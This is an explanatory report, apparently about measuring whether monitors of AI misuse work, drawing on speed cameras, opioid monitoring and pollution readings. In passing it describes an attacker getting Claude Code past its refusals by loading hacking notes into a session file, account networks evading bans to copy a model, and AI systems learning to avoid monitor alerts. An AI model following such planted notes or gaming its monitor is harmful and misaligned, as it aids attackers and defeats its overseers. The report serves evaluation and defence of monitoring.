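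Speeding rose immediately after the change. Brampton kept its cameras running as measuring devices, and CP24 (2025) reports that they recorded 31,581 speeding incidents in the week before the change and 71,258 in the week after. The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) reports that the share of drivers going at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2.0% to 8.1% across 104 former camera sites. CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026) adds that operating speeds rose at 101 of those sites. There was no comparison group, but chance is not a plausible explanation for such a sudden and consistent increase.

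The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Toronto had the following numbers of fatal crashes from December to May:

| Period | Cameras issuing tickets | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---:|
| 2021–22 | Yes | 25 |
| 2022–23 | Yes | 16 |
| 2023–24 | Yes | 21 |
| 2024–25 | Yes | 17 |
| 2025–26 | No | 25 |

The last figure is 27% above the average for the four periods with cameras. If fatal crashes are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% fewer crashes to twice as many. CP24 compared the latest period with only the previous three, leaving out 2021–22, which made the rise look more consistent than it was. Only two of the 25 crashes happened within 100 metres of a former camera site, so the ban could explain the whole rise only if it also changed how people drove elsewhere.

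Comparing annual totals can lead to the same mistake. In 2025 there were 39 deaths, the fewest in a decade, and the year after such a low count will usually be worse. Global News' *Group blames speed camera removal for 560% increase in speeding* (2026) quotes campaigners who compared that count with a projected 49 deaths in 2026. CityNews' *Toronto streets ‘significantly more dangerous one year after speed camera ban* (2026) reports 40 deaths in 2026 by mid-November, which is a rate of about 46 a year.

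It's also unclear how much of the 2025 low was due to cameras. Toronto doubled its number of cameras that year, but CityNews' *‘Hogwash’* (2026) reports that the city also installed almost 700 speed humps and cushions. City staff rightly say they need more time to measure the effect on deaths.

### Finding a comparison group for an AI monitor

Empirical Bayes corrects for regression to the mean, but it can't separate the effect of a monitor from the effects of other changes in the same month. To do that, the company needs a comparison with similar activity that the new monitor doesn't cover, which four designs could provide.

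| Design | Main assumption | AI example | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Monitoring one account doesn't change what happens on others | Half of a chatbot's new accounts get a scam monitor | Scammers with several accounts switch to unmonitored ones |
| Staggered introduction | Apart from the monitor, harm would change in the same way in early and late groups | Business customers of a coding agent get a monitor for destructive commands in 12 monthly batches, in random order | A model update reaches some batches before others |
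| Difference-in-differences | Without the monitor, both groups would have followed the same trend | A fraud monitor covers English conversations first, with Spanish ones as the comparison | The company chose English because of a bad quarter |
| Cut-off in a risk score | Accounts just above and just below the cut-off are otherwise alike | Staff review accounts that score 0.80 or more | Something else also changes at 0.80 |

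All four designs need a record of harm that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as banks' fraud reports.

Mountain and colleagues call a randomised trial arguably the best approach for road safety, and it probably is for AI monitoring too. If the company randomly assigns enough accounts to be monitored or not, both halves will contain equally unlucky accounts. Regression to the mean then affects both equally, and the company need not estimate μ. But users who affect one another can badly distort the result. For example, if each half would have had 100 scams, the monitor might stop 40 in its half, and the scammers might repeat 20 of those from accounts in the other half. The company would then count 60 scams in the monitored half and 120 in the other and claim a 50% reduction, when the total had fallen only from 200 to 180, or 10%. News of the monitor could also deter scammers in both halves,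 which would make the monitor look less effective than it was. The company can reduce both problems by assigning linked accounts, such as those that share a payment card or an employer, to the same half.

Staggered introduction is easier to fit into a normal product launch. The company should compare monitored and unmonitored batches within the same month. Suppose an update in month six makes the coding agent run far fewer destructive commands for everyone. Most of the monitored months come after the update, so a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the improvement to the monitor. Comparing batches within month seven would avoid this error, as long as the company gives every batch the update on the same day and keeps the monitor's version fixed. The company should also report results separately for each version of the model, since a monitor may prevent a lot of harm with a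 model that often runs destructive commands and almost none with one that rarely does.

The trucking study described earlier used difference-in-differences, with large carriers as the comparison for small ones. Suppose a company starts monitoring only its English conversations. Fraud in them then falls from 300 cases a quarter to 180, while fraud in Spanish conversations falls from 200 to 160, a 20% drop. If English fraud would also have fallen by 20% without the monitor, to 240 cases, the monitor prevented 60 cases, a 25% reduction. If it would have fallen by 40 cases, as Spanish fraud did, to 260, the monitor prevented 80 cases, a 31% reduction. The company should choose between these calculations before it sees the data.

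Neither calculation corrects for regression to the mean. If English conversations normally produced 225 cases a quarter and 300 was unusually high, a general fall of 20% would bring the count to 180 even if the monitor had no effect. Data from several earlier quarters would show whether the counts in the two languages usually rose and fell together and whether 300 was unusual.

A company that insists on monitoring its riskiest accounts can set a cut-off score for review, such as 0.80, and compare accounts just above and below it. Chance probably raised a score of 0.81 about as much as a score of 0.79, so regression to the mean should be nearly the same on both sides. If harm otherwise changes smoothly with the score, a sudden drop in harm at 0.80 is the effect of the review. The company has to use the score from before the review began, and a model update that rescored everyone halfway through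 would mix the two sides. The comparison also fails if the company puts spending limits on the same accounts, or if users learn to keep their scores just below the cut-off. Even a valid result applies only to accounts near the cut-off and doesn't show what the review achieves for accounts that score 0.99.

### Sample size when harm is rare

Suppose that one new chatbot account in 10,000 leads to a confirmed scam victim within three months. The company randomly assigns accounts to two equal groups and wants an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction at the usual 5% significance level. That is a realistic target, since the imaginary monitoring process in the previous section prevented about 27% of the harm. If p₁ is the rate of harm without the monitor and p₂ the rate with it, the number of accounts needed in each group is approximately

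n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00007, n is about 1.5 million, or three million accounts in total. Smaller effects need far more.

| Reduction to detect | Accounts per group | Expected victims without the monitor | Expected victims with it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 470,000 | 47 | 24 |
| 30% | 1.5 million | 148 | 104 |
| 10% | 14.9 million | 1,490 | 1,341 |

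The trial has to record about the same number of victims however rare the harm is, so if the harm were ten times rarer, the company would need ten times as many accounts. If the company assigns linked accounts together, it also has to multiply n by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of accounts in a linked group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With five accounts per group and a correlation of 0.25, that doubles the trial to six million accounts.

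In a smaller trial, with 100,000 accounts per group, the company would expect ten victims without the monitor and seven with it. It would have only about an 11% chance of detecting that difference, so a non-significant result would be almost no evidence about whether the monitor works. Similarly, if cameras reduced fatal crashes across Toronto by 30%, the city would need more than five December-to-May periods with cameras, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

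No company can run such a trial for a catastrophe that might happen once in a decade. It could pool data on less severe cases with other companies, or plant test cases to measure whether the process would catch an attempt in time. With either method, it would still have to guess how far the result applies to the catastrophe itself.

### Leaving some accounts without the new monitor

If the scam monitor reduces harm by 30%, then during the trial of three million accounts, scammers in the comparison group will take money from about 44 people whom the monitor would have protected. Most of these people won't be customers of the company, and none will have agreed to take part.

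In the Liverpool press release, Linda Mountain explains that road-safety researchers avoided control groups because leaving dangerous sites without cameras could lead to deaths. But this assumes that the cameras work, which the research was meant to find out. Monitoring can also cause harm, such as the extra caesareans in the fetal monitoring trials or a scam monitor's wrongful suspensions. Until somebody has measured both the benefits and the harms, it isn't obvious whether the monitored group or the control group is better off. A company that skips the trial may also run a useless monitor for years while believing that it has dealt with the problem.

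The comparison group should keep every existing protection and lack only the new monitor. If the company has enough reviewers for only half of its accounts, the other half will lack the monitor anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose between accounts of similar risk. If the company introduces the monitor in stages, every account eventually gets it.

If the company runs the new monitor silently on the comparison group, it can later count what the monitor would have caught. But staff who could see the alerts would be watching fraud happen and doing nothing, which is much harder to defend than not having looked. The company could avoid this by storing the scores where nobody can read them until the trial ends. Signs of danger to life should be an exception and go to a reviewer immediately in both groups. The company should also act in both groups whenever a victim or a bank reports a scam.

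Someone independent of the monitoring team should check the results partway through the trial and be able to stop it under a rule written in advance. The rule has to use a stricter threshold than the usual 5% significance level, because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. If the monitor is very effective, the comparison group gets it early. If wrongful suspensions are much more common than expected, the company switches the monitor off.

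## Testing whether harm moves elsewhere

A well-run trial could show that a scam monitor cut fraud by 30% on one company's chatbot, even if every scammer it stopped had switched to another company's chatbot. An evaluator has to check for this displacement to find out whether fewer people lost money.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, separates displacement in place and time from changes of target, tactics or type of crime. It notes that one project can cause several kinds at once. For AI misuse, these kinds are probably the most relevant:

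| What changes | Example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A banned scammer signs up under another name | Payment cards, phone numbers or devices shared with banned accounts |
| Provider | The scammer moves to another company's chatbot | Linked accounts at other companies |
| Model | The scammer downloads an open-weight model | Victims' reports and files on seized or exposed servers |
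| Time | The scammer works at weekends, when no reviewer is on duty | Harm by hour and day |
| Method | The scammer splits one suspicious request into ten ordinary ones | Victims' losses, whatever the method |

Monitoring can also reduce harm in places it doesn't cover. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes as the opposite of displacement. A scammer who doesn't know which conversations a company examines may give up on all of them. A monitor on one service may lead police to someone who was cheating people through three others.

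Displacement is more likely when offenders are determined, know where the monitoring ends, and can easily switch to something that works about as well. Diffusion is more likely when they act on impulse or can't tell what is monitored. So a company that publishes exactly which products it monitors helps outsiders judge its coverage, but also shows offenders which products it doesn't monitor.

### Calculating how much harm moved

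In 2003, the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in a likely destination with the change in the monitored area. Let R be the number of incidents in the monitored area, D the number in the likely destination, and C the number in a control area that neither the monitoring nor the displacement should affect. With 1 for the period before monitoring and 2 for the period after, the quotient is

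(D₂/C₂ − D₁/C₁) / (R₂/C₂ − R₁/C₁).

Suppose incidents fall from 100 to 60 in the monitored area and rise from 50 to 60 in the destination, while the control area stays at 200. The quotient is then

(60/200 − 50/200) / (60/200 − 100/200) = 0.05 / −0.20 = −0.25.

The monitored area had 40 fewer incidents and the destination had 10 more, so displacement offset a quarter of the reduction. A quotient of −1 would mean that displacement offset all of it, and a quotient below −1 would mean that monitoring made things worse overall. A positive quotient means that the destination improved too. These readings assume that harm fell in the monitored area relative to the control.

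A related formula, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends, gives the total net effect as a number of incidents:

(R₁ × C₂/C₁ − R₂) + (D₁ × C₂/C₁ − D₂) = (100 − 60) + (50 − 60) = 30.

The control area can change the result a lot. If incidents there had fallen from 200 to 180, the evaluator would have expected 90 incidents in the monitored area and 45 in the destination without any monitoring. Monitoring would then have prevented only 30 incidents in the monitored area and added 15 in the destination, giving a quotient of −0.5 and a net effect of 15.

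The result is also very uncertain because the counts are so small. If incidents are independent, the 95% range for the change in the destination runs from about 13 fewer incidents to 33 more. Even if the gain of 40 were exactly right, the data would be consistent with anything from some diffusion to losing four-fifths of the gain. With ten times as many incidents everywhere, the range would narrow to a loss of about 7% to 43% of the gain. The quotient is meaningless when the monitor had almost no effect. If incidents in the monitored area had fallen only from 100 to 98, the same rise in the destination would give a quotient of −5.

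The hardest choice is where to look for displaced harm. Police can measure crime in the streets around new cameras, but a chatbot has no surrounding area to measure. An evaluator would have to use forum posts and past cases to work out where offenders would probably go, and name those places before seeing the data. Otherwise, the evaluator could pick whichever competitor happened to have unusually low or high misuse that quarter.

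### Cameras on streets and roads

In the physical world, displacement is less common than one might expect. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of research on security cameras and found a modest fall in crime. The effects were largest and most consistent in car parks, and larger where staff actively watched the pictures. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the review covered 76 studies, and displacement appeared in six of 50, while 15 showed evidence of diffusion, meaning that the benefits spread to nearby areas.

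Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, reached a similar conclusion about policing concentrated on small areas. They called displacement "far from inevitable" and thought diffusion of benefits was more likely.

These reviews are a reason not to assume that AI misuse always moves elsewhere. But a study may find no displacement because it was too small to detect it or measured the wrong places. AI misuse may also move more easily than car theft, because someone banned from a chatbot can open a competitor's in another browser tab, while a thief who leaves a guarded car park has to find another one, travel there and learn its risks.

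Tang (2017), in *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?*, measured displacement around 2,548 fixed cameras in Great Britain. He compared each site with sites that would get a camera later, and his preferred analysis used only the three years before and after each installation. He then repeated the comparison for every 100-metre band up to two kilometres from the camera.

| Distance from the camera | Change after installation |
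|---|---|
| 0 to 500 metres | 20% fewer collisions and 31% fewer serious injuries in the preferred analysis |
| Beyond 700 metres | No further improvement in safety |
| Beyond 1.5 kilometres | Suggestive evidence of a small rise in collisions, serious injuries and deaths |

Tang suspects that some drivers speed up after passing the camera. He describes the rise farther away as small compared with the benefit close to the camera, so most of the gain seems to have been real. His design may not remove all the regression to the mean described in the previous section, but any that remains affects the size of the benefit near the camera more than the pattern with distance.

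Small increases in collisions can add up if they cover enough road. Tang's preferred estimate is 1.13 fewer collisions a year on the kilometre of road around each camera. A rise of 0.1 collisions a year per kilometre would cancel that if it extended over about 11 kilometres, and a rise that small would be very hard to detect on any one stretch. Tang also counted collisions only on the camera's own road, so he could not detect any that moved to side streets because drivers changed route. But his results were similar on motorways and main roads, where drivers have fewer alternative routes, which suggests that diversion doesn't explain much of the fall.

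An AI company faces the same difficulty if its banned users scatter. Forty banned scammers might show up in a competitor's figures if they all move there, but they probably won't show up anywhere if they spread over 20 services.

### Prescription monitoring and heroin deaths

A much less encouraging example comes from the United States, where states run prescription drug monitoring programmes. These are databases in which doctors and pharmacists can look up a patient's past prescriptions for drugs such as opioid painkillers. A doctor can refuse to prescribe opioids to a patient who is collecting them from several doctors at once. Many states required doctors to check the database before prescribing.

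*Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), summarises a study by Balestra, Liebert, Maestas and Sherry. The study compared states that introduced the programmes at different times. After a state introduced one, 13% fewer patients got an opioid prescription, and deaths from the class of opioids that includes common painkillers such as oxycodone fell by 7%. But deaths from heroin and fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid often mixed with heroin or sold as heroin, rose enough to cancel that reduction. Hospital admissions followed the same pattern.

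The researchers also estimate that only one in six of the people who lost access to prescription opioids started using heroin. Yet deaths from street drugs replaced all the deaths prevented, presumably because street drugs are much more likely to kill. An evaluator who counted only the people who switched would have greatly underestimated the damage, so the severity weights described earlier matter for displacement too.

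Other studies disagree about nearly every part of this. The table separates deaths involving prescription-type opioids from other overdose deaths, since a change in one can hide a change in the other. It includes two studies of laws that made checks compulsory, *Electronic prescription monitoring and the opioid epidemic* (Kc, Kim and Liu, 2022) and *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Laws* (Joshi, Jent and colleagues, 2025). For the first study, the results on deaths come from Emory Business' *Mandated restrictions on opioid prescriptions have unintended and deadly consequences* (2024).

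| Study | Policy | Deaths involving prescription-type opioids | Other overdose deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBER | Any programme | Down 7% | Heroin and fentanyl deaths cancelled the fall |
| Kc and colleagues | Compulsory checks | No fall | Heroin deaths up by perhaps 50% |
| Joshi and colleagues | Compulsory checks | No clear change (−7% to +3%) | All opioid deaths together up 15% |

By contrast, *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* linked compulsory checks to fewer deaths from natural opioids and methadone. Recovery Research Institute's *Prescription drug monitoring programs reduce opioid prescriptions and overdose for adolescents and young adults* reports a study that found fewer overdoses in those age groups, perhaps because fewer of them were already dependent and had a reason to look for a substitute. *Prescription drug monitoring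 programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events* found that compulsory checks changed neither prescribing nor the risk of an adverse event among older patients leaving hospital after surgery, so there was no reduction that could have moved harm elsewhere.

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Joshi and colleagues point out that early studies cover years when prescription drugs caused most opioid deaths, while later ones cover the spread of heroin and fentanyl. Their own study runs from 2013 to 2020, when the number of states with compulsory checks rose from two to 36 and overdose deaths doubled. They adjusted for other laws and for trends in each county, but if fentanyl reached a state at about the same time as the checks began, their estimate would attribute some of the deaths it caused to the checks. Their average also combines groups with different results. After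 checks became compulsory, deaths involving prescription-type opioids rose by 11% among Black people and 14% among Hispanic people, and didn't change significantly among white people.

Patients could also avoid monitoring by going to a neighbouring state that has no programme. In *Regulation attenuation*, Avilova (2021) studied how this affects the programme in their home state. Similarly, users could avoid one AI company's monitor by switching to a company that has none.

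Even with opioids, a crackdown doesn't have to push people towards something worse. *Regulating quasi-legal markets* studied state laws on pain clinics, some of which had been prescribing opioids far too freely. Prescriptions to older and disabled patients fell, as did deaths from prescription opioids, and the study did not detect a rise in deaths from illicit opioids.

Opioids are probably close to the worst case for displacement, because dependence gives people a strong reason to find a substitute. Most people who misuse a chatbot have no such need, but a state-backed hacking group or a full-time scammer may be about as determined, and these groups and scammers may cause much of the harm.

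### Banned users and replacement accounts

The simplest kind of displacement in AI is to open another account with the same company. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second ChatGPT account, as OpenAI discovered after the attack. How much a ban achieves against someone who always comes back depends on how long each account lasts and how long it takes to replace. If an account does harm for d days before the ban and the user needs g days to get going again, then the share of harm that the bans prevent is

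g / (d + g).

If detection takes 20 days and getting a new account takes one (d = 20, g = 1), bans prevent about 5% of the harm. Cutting detection to two days would raise that to 33%, and so would leaving detection at 20 days but making the user wait ten days for a new account. The company might ban far more accounts with faster detection than with the longer wait, though both prevent the same share of harm.

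Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of replacement at scale. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, distilled Claude in violation of Anthropic's terms of service. It counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account.

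Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services that resell it. These services ran networks of accounts across Anthropic's own service and several cloud platforms, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. With that many accounts already open, g is close to zero, and banning one account barely slows the network. Anthropic has responded with tools that detect coordinated accounts, so it can act on many together, and with stricter checks on the kinds of account the networks most often faked.

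Anthropic's evidence shows that banned accounts came back, but not how well the bans worked, because Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it banned, how quickly the networks replaced them, or whether the total amount of copying fell. Anthropic also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported, so outside confirmation is valuable. Some comes from OpenAI, which, Just Security reports, told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions too.

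OpenAI's account doesn't mean that DeepSeek moved from one company to the other, because a company that wants to copy the best models has good reason to copy several at the same time. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An analyst who saw only the older model's traffic might have wrongly credited a monitor with the drop.

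### One attacker, two AI services

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Israeli company Gambit Security uncovered the attack and described it in a blog post on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*. Live Science attributes the attack to a small group, while Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator.

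Gambit found the case through its own research, not through either AI company. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to observe hackers online when they came across publicly accessible evidence, including long conversations with Claude. Check Point counts 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led to 5,317 commands across 34 sessions.

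This looks like ordinary use of several tools rather than displacement between providers, because the two services did different jobs. The attacker used Claude Code to break in and move around, and GPT-4.1 to analyze the stolen data. The results then helped the attacker decide what to ask Claude next. Anthropic also seems to have acted too late to have caused the attacker to use GPT-4.1. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and then banned the accounts, by which time the attacker had already used both services.

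The attacker did change method, however. Claude at first refused requests that it recognised as an attack. Check Point reports that the attacker then pasted a long set of hacking notes into a file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session, and Claude followed the notes in later sessions. The attacker was responding to the model's refusals rather than to a monitor, but someone who can get around refusals that way may well look for a way around a monitor.

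Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, appears to link the case to a group that was still setting up servers in June, after the bans. If the link is right, banning the accounts did not stop the attacker, though the group might have done more without the bans.

Check Point describes a better candidate for displacement: EvilTokens, a service that sells ready-made phishing attacks. The service used Llama models, Meta's open-weight family, to search stolen emails for payment details and write fraudulent messages. It used an OpenAI model only to translate. Check Point thinks the sellers deliberately kept the riskiest writing away from OpenAI's closer monitoring and gave its model a task that looks innocent. That is plausible, but price and quality could also explain the choice. Check Point itself says that the smallest Llama model suited cheap, high-volume work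 and that OpenAI's model was the strongest at languages.

To claim that monitoring caused an offender to move to another service, an evaluator would want evidence that the offender started using the second service, or used it more, for the same task soon after being banned or blocked on the first. The evaluator would also need to know how often similar offenders who had not been banned did the same. It also helps if offenders state their motive. Check Point found a forum user who advised others to run open-weight models on their own machines to avoid monitoring, though another user insisted that commercial models were effective and their restrictions easy to remove.

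### What open-weight models change

No AI company can monitor or ban a person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The sellers of EvilTokens, however, ran Llama models through Groq, a company that hosts models for customers and could in principle monitor that use. Open weights therefore let offenders avoid monitoring completely only if they have the hardware and skill to run the models themselves.

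The value of monitoring the best hosted models therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind them. A general benchmark score is a poor measure of that lag, because open-weight models may match the best hosted models at writing scam messages and still be far behind at breaking into networks. A company should test open-weight models on the misuse it is worried about, and repeat the test whenever a strong new one comes out.

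Even a short lag can be worth a good deal. Imagine that a new hosted model makes a particular fraud possible, and that a monitor prevents 40 cases a month. If every scammer it stops switches to an equally good open-weight model as soon as one appears, the total number of cases prevented is 40 times the lag in months:

| Lag | Cases prevented before the switch |
|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 40 |
| 6 months | 240 |
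| 12 months | 480 |

The delay prevents more harm if defenders use it to prepare. Banks could add a check that blocks the fraud, or a software company could fix the flaw that attackers would have exploited, before the scammers or attackers switch to a new model. Delay alone may achieve little against someone planning a single catastrophic act, since such a person can often wait.

Anthropic argues that distillation shortens the lag, because a company can copy an ability in a fraction of the time needed to develop it independently, and then publish the weights. If so, a monitor that slows copying also makes other monitors more useful. Nobody has published a measurement of that effect.

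Moving also takes money and effort. Suppose the profits of 100 scam campaigns are spread evenly between zero and $10,000. If moving reduces each campaign's profit by $2,000, through hardware, set-up time and a weaker model, about 20 are no longer worth running. Harm falls by roughly a fifth, even though all the remaining campaigns have left the monitored service.

The substitute may also work less well. If monitoring stops 40 attempts and 30 of them move to a model that succeeds half as often, the displaced attempts do as much harm as 15 of the original ones. Displacement then cancels 37.5% of the reduction in harm, even though 75% of the attempts moved. With opioids, by contrast, the substitute was deadlier. Criminals don't have to accept a worse model, though. Check Point describes a hacking operation that collected passwords for AI services from other people's computers, which lets an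 offender use a leading model under an innocent customer's name.

### What AI companies would have to share

No company can measure displacement to its competitors from its own records. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities, and industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. That helps each company find accounts to ban. To measure how much harm moved, the companies would also have to share:

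- the date and reason for each ban or restriction, and a similar record for comparable users whom the company did not restrict
- coded versions of phone numbers, payment cards and device identifiers, so that somebody can match the same person at different companies
- the date on which each matched account opened, and its harmful activity by month both before and after the ban
- the share of activity that each company monitors and its estimated detection rate, by month, because a competitor that improves its monitor will record more misuse even if nobody moves
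- the dates of new models, price changes and outages, which also make people switch.

Suppose company A bans 1,000 users whose risk scores are just above its threshold and leaves alone another 1,000 whose scores are just below it. An independent body matches both groups to accounts at company B and counts harmful sessions per month. Records from before the ban show which users moved to company B and which were already using both services.

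| | Banned, before | Banned, after | Not banned, before | Not banned, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At company A | 2,000 | 300 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| At company B | 400 | 700 | 400 | 400 |

The users who weren't banned show what would probably have happened without the bans. The bans reduced harmful sessions at A by 1,500 (1,800 − 300) and increased them at B by 300 (700 − 400), so a fifth of the harm removed from A moved to B. Anyone who looked only at B after the bans would have found 700 harmful sessions by people banned from A and might have concluded that all 700 had moved there, more than twice the estimated 300. The 300 harmful sessions that remained at A came from people who returned under new accounts, so the companies also have to match accounts within A.

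Matching will miss people who use a new phone and a stolen card. If it finds only half of the relevant accounts at B, the true increase there could be 600 sessions, or 40% of the gain. Even 600 could be too low, because determined offenders are the most likely both to move and to escape matching. The companies could estimate the match rate by having testers open accounts at both, using evasion methods from real cases.

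Sharing this much about users is a serious intrusion, especially for those whom a company banned by mistake. The independent body could hold the coded identifiers, return only totals to the companies, and delete the codes when the study ends. It should not let a company use a match to ban someone, because that would spread one company's errors to the others and change the behaviour the study is trying to measure.

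None of this would capture people who run open-weight models at home. Check Point notes that the operations it describes came to light through attackers' mistakes or AI companies' monitoring, so an attacker who makes no mistakes and runs their own model may leave no trace that AI was involved. Investigators who examine a break-in or seize a scammer's computer could record any AI models they find and when they were used. Those cases wouldn't be a random sample, but a steady rise in the share involving self-hosted models after a new monitor was introduced would be a warning that misuse may be moving to them. Bank and police records of total losses would still include the harm, whichever model the offender used.

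## Testing whether the monitored learn to game the monitor

Gaming can improve the monitor's figures while the harm stays where it was, whereas harm that moves to another service still leaves evidence somewhere.

Users, AI systems and the companies that run monitors can all game a monitor. Users can learn roughly what triggers an alert and change how a request looks without changing its purpose. An AI system can learn to avoid alerts without anyone intending it, if its training rewards behaviour that the monitor doesn't flag. A company has a reason to game its own monitor when regulators or customers judge it by figures it produces itself. It could, for example, relabel severe alerts as moderate.

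A measure is useful because it normally rises and falls with something people care about. People rewarded for improving the measure can either improve the thing itself or improve only the measure. The second is often much easier. A company that has to cut its recorded violations by 10% might spend $1 million retraining its model, or it might narrow the definition of a violation in an afternoon. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. If ten teams each try a change and the company keeps the one that lowers recorded violations most, it will sometimes keep a change that didn't reduce actual violations. Training an AI system is a similar process of trial and selection, repeated far more often.

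OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's most capable released model, includes a harmless example of a scoring loophole. One test scores answers to medical questions against a list of points, so a long answer can score better than a short one of the same quality. Because this loophole was already known, OpenAI could correct for it by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

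Pollution regulators have dealt with gaming for much longer, and satellites have let economists check the official readings.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

The US Clean Air Act limits the concentration of small particles in outdoor air. Many monitoring stations measure them only one day in six, because staff have to collect samples and analyse them in a laboratory. Measuring on this schedule costs about $21,000 a year per site, against $41,000 for daily measurement. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead, so anyone can look up which days will be measured.

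In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used daily satellite measurements of airborne particles to compare monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Almost nothing else follows a six-day cycle, so another explanation is hard to think of. There was no gap around stations that measured every day, or around stations that mostly followed the same calendar but tracked pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 of the one-in-six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared because the air got dirtier on the days that used to be monitored. So the polluters had been polluting less on monitored days rather than moving pollution to other days.

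The gap averaged 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle reading for the previous month was above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and it was close to zero when the air had been clean. If pollution at ground level differed by the same 7%, a county whose station recorded an average of 14.5 would appear to comply even though its true average was about 15.3.

Local governments seem to have been involved. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to start one on a monitored day. They bear part of the penalty for breaking the limit, and they see pollution data that individual factories usually don't have.

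Zou's results support measuring more often as a remedy. At stations that measured one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant. Zou is less sure that secret random dates would work, because the fieldwork needs planning and local officials, who would have to know the dates, have a reason to leak them.

Pollution monitoring stations can also miss readings at convenient times, such as when high pollution is expected. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 US monitors for this. One in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns. It is worth testing whether gaps in an AI company's logs are likewise more common when something has gone wrong.

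### Chinese cities lose control of their readings

Until about 2013, Chinese cities collected their own air-quality data and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. Officials' promotions depended partly on the results. The government then connected the stations to a system that sends readings to Beijing and the public every hour.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each station's exact switching date, adjusting for weather and season. The reported concentration of particles up to 10 micrometres across (PM10) rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level afterwards. Satellite readings did not change, so the air had not got worse. The instruments and methods for measuring PM10 also stayed the same.

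Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no significant change. Officials had much less to gain from altering these readings, because PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. A technical fault would be unlikely to produce a pattern that matches officials' incentives so closely.

The 35% jump suggests that the true average was about 35% above the reported one. The researchers' own reconstruction, which uses satellite and weather data, puts the gap at 29%. Of 74 cities with good enough data for separate estimates, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger jumps.

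Automation worked well here because the people judged by the readings no longer controlled them. It may also have reduced pollution. *Informed Enforcement* found that real-time monitors in China led officials to enforce the rules against local firms more often and to choose their targets better, and that total pollution fell.

### Smokestack monitors that disagreed with a satellite

Automated monitoring was less convincing when the polluters ran the monitors themselves. Chinese coal plants had to install devices that continuously record the sulphur dioxide in their smoke. In July 2014, the legal limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most places, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions.

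*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the plants' readings with satellite measurements of the air within 35 kilometres. A satellite can't separate one plant's smoke from its neighbours', so the comparison used only the 35 plants that each had at least half of the local coal-power capacity.

| Region | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Change in smokestack readings | Change in satellite readings |
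|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Less strict | 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Strictest | 50 | −51% | No change |

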